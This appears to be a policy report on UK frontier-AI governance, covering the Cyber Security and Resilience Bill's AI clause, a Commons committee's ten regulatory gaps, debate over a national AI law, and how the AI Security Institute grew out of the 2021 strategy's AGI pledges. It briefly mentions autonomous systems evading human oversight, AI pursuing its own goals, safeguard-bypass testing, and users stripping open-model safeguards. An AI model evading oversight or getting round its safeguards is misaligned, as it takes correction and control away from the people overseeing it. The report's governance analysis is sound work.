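Ministers then turned to legislation through a bill on a neighbouring subject. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and health and extends them to data centres and critical suppliers. On 12 October 2026 the government announced that it would explore strengthening the bill and the wider regime against risks from AI, including loss of control, where autonomous systems evade human oversight. It would also look at how organisations could report near misses. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan told MPs the same day that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own products (*Artificial Intelligence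 Policy*, 2026).

The government tabled its amendment a week later. The official aim is to understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details are to follow in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an act and Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend. The government promised to consult industry first.

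Smith (2026), who opposed the clause, read it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If an energy company used an AI model, Smith argued, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or order it to test them, and punish it for refusing. Smith also objected that the clause arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament about one day to examine it. The procedural objection holds even if ministers intend to use the powers only narrowly, because much would depend on regulations they had yet to write.

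Either way, the clause differs from the law Labour promised in 2024. It addresses AI through the security of essential services, so a model that was dangerous in another way, such as by helping people make biological weapons, would probably fall outside it.

### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry in October 2026 with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then questioned four large AI companies. It also promised, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), to judge the cyber bill's new protections against the evidence it heard. Its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November. The MPs found that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance" and identified ten gaps.

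- No definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable
- No legal power to obtain access to models
- No independent verification of companies' safety claims
- Too few controls on how developers train, contain and use models before release
- No requirement for evidence of safety before release
- No compulsory reporting of incidents
- No power to restrict or halt deployment
- Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model for anyone to download
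- Inadequate rules on liability and redress
- Too little protection for whistleblowers

The first gap may be the hardest to close. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The committee believes a government accountable to Parliament should make such decisions, but at present companies make most of them. To fill the gaps, the committee proposed targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

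The prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved some way towards the committee's position on 30 November, when Byrne and other MPs questioned him. He set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks with rapid reporting of incidents, independent verification of how developers manage risk, and AI for good. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, welcomed them as close to the committee's own. But Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation about global guardrails, to continue during the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, objected that "principles are not laws".

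### The case against a national law, and the case for one

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a national AI law in a BBC interview on 6 December. He said that Britain relies on sector-based oversight (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). This was also the policy in 2018. He argued that it is "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

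The case against an AI law rests mainly on access to frontier models. American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, and if they found British rules burdensome, they could release their products in the UK late or not at all. That would hurt security as well as growth, since defenders need the same tools as attackers. In two government pilots, frontier AI had already helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in public systems. According to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, officials also fear that a new regulator could lead companies to withdraw the early access to American models that they now voluntarily give the AI Security Institute. On this view, a British law would leave Britain knowing less about the race between the US and China without slowing it.

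Supporters of a law can reply that voluntary access is least reliable when it matters most, because a company with something to hide, or in a hurry to beat a competitor, has the strongest reason to stop cooperating. The committee pointed out that the present arrangement doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Byrne argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain even if it is developed elsewhere, as it does for other imported products. The committee also sees an economic case for a law, because businesses and the public will be slow to adopt technology they don't trust.

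Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation for the delays. But the EU has a comprehensive AI law and the UK does not, so the difference of four percentage points is a better guide than the 7% to how much such a law might reduce access to models. It is still a rough guide, because the EU is a bigger market and companies have more reason to accept its rules.

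Reynolds's argument is also stronger against some measures than others. Compulsory testing could delay a release, and Reynolds said explicitly that it should not become a legal duty. Protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents and clarifying who pays for harm would not require a company to delay a release, although a company could still dislike these measures enough to stay away. The government seems to accept part of this, because its October clause is about learning from incidents.

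Both sides want international rules, and the G20 presidency gives the UK a chance to propose them. But such rules need US and Chinese support, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) makes clear, and Britain can't compel either country.

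## The passage on AGI risk and the AI Security Institute

The governance chapter of the 2021 strategy ends with a short passage on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual tasks people can do. The UK Government said there that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A non-aligned system pursues goals that its builders or users did not intend.

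The passage on AGI risk was a change of tone. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Boris Johnson had warned the UN about "pink-eyed terminators" in 2019, but no policy followed at the time.

An earlier passage in the strategy is more cautious. Ministers acknowledged that AI has a long record of failed predictions and that AGI might seem like science fiction, but said concern about it was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". They linked to a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* on existential risk. The government's "first focus" would be the economic and social effects of existing AI systems. It would also watch how the technology developed and steer it in "a peaceful, human-aligned direction".

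Four pledges went with this position:

- By 22 March 2022 the government would set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning on AI safety. Horizon scanning means looking systematically for early signs of new developments and risks.
- The Office for AI would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks. This would include evaluating the government's own technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure.
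- The government would monitor progress in AI in a "more precise and timely" way.
- It would work with national security bodies, the armed forces and leading researchers to learn how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

The commitment to horizon scanning was the only one with a deadline, and it appears only in the strategy's summary table. The numbered list at the end of the chapter instead includes the Office for AI's coordinating role, with no deadline. Commitments to "coordinate" or "work with" are as hard to check as commitments to "consider" or "explore".

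### How people received it in 2021

Two researchers who worked on these risks, Toby Ord of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, welcomed the strategy in a joint statement.

Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh praised the government for recognising its responsibility to anticipate long-term risks, and offered to help. They also wanted money for horizon scanning, progress monitoring and safety research in the coming Spending Review. Their institutes both studied catastrophic risk, so they had an interest in the government taking up the subject.

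The Entrepreneurs Network's *What was in the AI Strategy?* was also favourable. The think tank found it "encouraging" that the government had considered long-term risk, but cautioned that the commitments were high-level and that delivery was what mattered.

The economist Wim Naudé was much less impressed with the strategy as a whole. He told Tech Monitor that national AI strategies were "unashamedly optimistic" and that the AI of the day was a "glorified regression technique", useful only at the margin. His comments were about economic value and privacy rather than AGI, but anyone who shared his view of the technology would probably have thought it too early to plan for AGI.

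### Little sign of delivery before 2023

The deadline for horizon scanning passed without any public sign of a new team. The UK Government did not mention AGI, horizon scanning or catastrophic risk in its 2022 progress report. The nearest entries concern the government's own use of AI, such as rules for ethical use at the intelligence agency GCHQ. The omission is weak evidence on its own, because the report was a poor record of the pledges in general. In *UK's National AI Strategy and governance*, Whittaker found it hard to match the report's contents to the 2021 actions.

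By contrast, the policy paper on regulation published the same day asked regulators, according to Ritchie and colleagues, to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". In 2022 most officials would have counted AGI as hypothetical. The paper was about regulators and the uses of AI in their sectors, so it did not withdraw the 2021 pledges, but it gave nobody a reason to work on them.

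In September 2022 the deputy head of the Office for AI updated the AI Council on the strategy's delivery. The minutes (AI Council, 2022) cover annual updates, priorities and a new subcommittee on skills, but not long-term safety. In May 2021, before the strategy was published, the government's chief scientific adviser told the AI Council about plans for a new horizon-scanning team (AI Council, 2021). These plans may be an early sign of work on long-term safety, but the team was to cover science and technology in general, so it would not have met a pledge about AI safety without further work.

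The March 2023 white paper brought back horizon scanning as one of the central functions to support regulators. A month later, 13 months after the deadline, officials were still consulting the AI Council on how to do it. In spring 2023 the fair verdict on all four pledges was *not traced*, though some work may have gone on in secret, particularly on national security.

### From the taskforce to the institute

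OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak became prime minister. The following spring, his government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses. The taskforce's first aim was largely economic, which was for Britain to have "sovereign capabilities" in such models and to adopt safe and reliable ones widely. Ministers copied its way of working from the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines.

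Safety became the taskforce's main purpose within months. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and discussed existential risk with Sunak. In June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. The government also put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter and warned against a race to AGI.

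Shortly before the summit, Sunak said that only the companies that made the most capable models were testing them, and that the government should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". The Government Office for Science published a discussion paper on the risks at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, Stuart Armstrong of the start-up Aligned AI summarised the paper's "bold claim" that frontier AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. The discussion paper is the closest match to the long-term risk assessment promised in 2021, although it appeared two years later and came from a different office.

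The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China and the EU were among the 29 signatories of its declaration, which singled out risks from frontier AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Governments and developers agreed to collaborate on testing models, and an international panel was to report regularly on the science. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the first government body of its kind. Its mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, which fairly describes the purpose of horizon scanning.

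In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and to leave out bias and freedom of speech. The institute continued to work on the concerns behind the AGI passage. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office reported that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were studying how to respond to AI-agent incidents, which could develop faster and spread more widely than other emergencies.

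AISI has been part of the Cabinet Office since July 2026. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) says it has "over a hundred" technical experts. In September, Jade Leung became both AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, which gives the institute a direct link to the taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The £100 million of 2023 was start-up funding, so it is a poor guide to the institute's annual spending, but it was far more than the EU or the United States gave their equivalents.

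### What the institute does with a model

AISI's tests fall broadly into two kinds. To test for dangerous capabilities, researchers give a model tasks that could help someone cause harm, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system, and measure how far it gets. To test safeguards, they try to make the model help with something its developer has told it to refuse. Both kinds are needed because a model's capabilities don't show how well it is protected against misuse. The institute also studies the effects of AI on people, and has published large experiments on AI persuasion in the journal *Science*.

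The AI Security Institute recently compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. It found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The gap matters because a developer can monitor a closed model and cut off anyone who misuses it. Nobody can do this with an open model that people run on their own machines, and users can often remove its safeguards. Defenders therefore have about half a year to prepare after a closed model first shows a new hacking ability, before an open model matches it. The result covers only cyber tasks and two recent open models, so the gap could be different in other fields, such as biology. It is still a good example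 of the precise and timely monitoring that the government promised in 2021.

### Whether AISI fulfils the 2021 pledges

AISI monitors AI progress, employs technical experts, works with national security bodies and studies catastrophic risks. These were the main subjects of the 2021 pledges, so AISI arguably counts as delivery. A minister who wanted to carry out the pledges properly might well have designed something similar.

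The timing suggests a different origin. Hardly any public activity took place for eighteen months, then a great deal within six months of ChatGPT's release. The taskforce began with an economic aim, which would be odd if officials had created it to carry out pledges on safety. In April 2023 DSIT's head of digital regulation led it, while the Office for AI, which was supposed to coordinate the long-term risk work, had a separate item on the AI Council's agenda. Wendy Hall, who had sat on the council, told Computer Weekly before the summit that much of the 2021 strategy was no longer the government's focus.

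The release of ChatGPT and Sunak's interest in the subject explain the creation of AISI better than the 2021 strategy does. The strategy's passage on AGI risk may have made the subject more respectable in Whitehall, but there is little evidence either way. This report's verdicts on the pledges depend more on what the government did than on why it did it.

| Pledge | What appeared | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
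| Horizon scanning on AI safety by March 2022 | AISI, from November 2023 | Delivered in changed form |
| Assessment of long-term risks, coordinated by the Office for AI | Government Office for Science paper in 2023, then AISI's research | Delivered in changed form |
| Evaluation of the government's technical expertise | No published evaluation, although AISI hired experts | Not traced |
| Closer monitoring of AI progress | AISI's evaluations | Delivered in changed form |
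| Work with security bodies and researchers on catastrophic risks | AISI's work, some of it with the National Cyber Security Centre | Delivered in changed form |

If the horizon scanning had started on time, the government would have had a team watching the field for eight months before ChatGPT came out, though it is unclear whether that team would have anticipated it.

### Access by consent

AISI has no legal right to examine a model before release, although MPs have proposed one. It relies on agreements with developers, such as its research partnership with Google DeepMind. US cooperation also seems to matter, since the Cabinet Office reported that the October 2026 evaluations followed work with developers and the US government.

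One argument for keeping access voluntary is that it has worked quickly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said AISI moved "as quickly as a tech startup" and began large-scale tests as soon as it received a model. Clark's company benefits from a friendly tester, but his praise is specific enough to count as some evidence. Companies may also tell a research partner about problems they would hide from an inspector, and a legal process could give them reasons to hand over only what the law required.

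The argument against is that companies decide which models AISI sees, when, and for how long. Sunak's remark about homework also applies here, because a company that can refuse an examination still has a good deal of control over its own assessment. AISI also can't stop a release if a test goes badly. In October, Narayan appealed to developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but this was not an order.

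In the same speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain created its factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. AISI has the opposite problem, with plenty of expertise but no law to enforce. It can test a public open-weight model without permission, but by then people have downloaded copies that the developer cannot recall. The developer's consent matters most before release, when a bad result could still change what the developer does.
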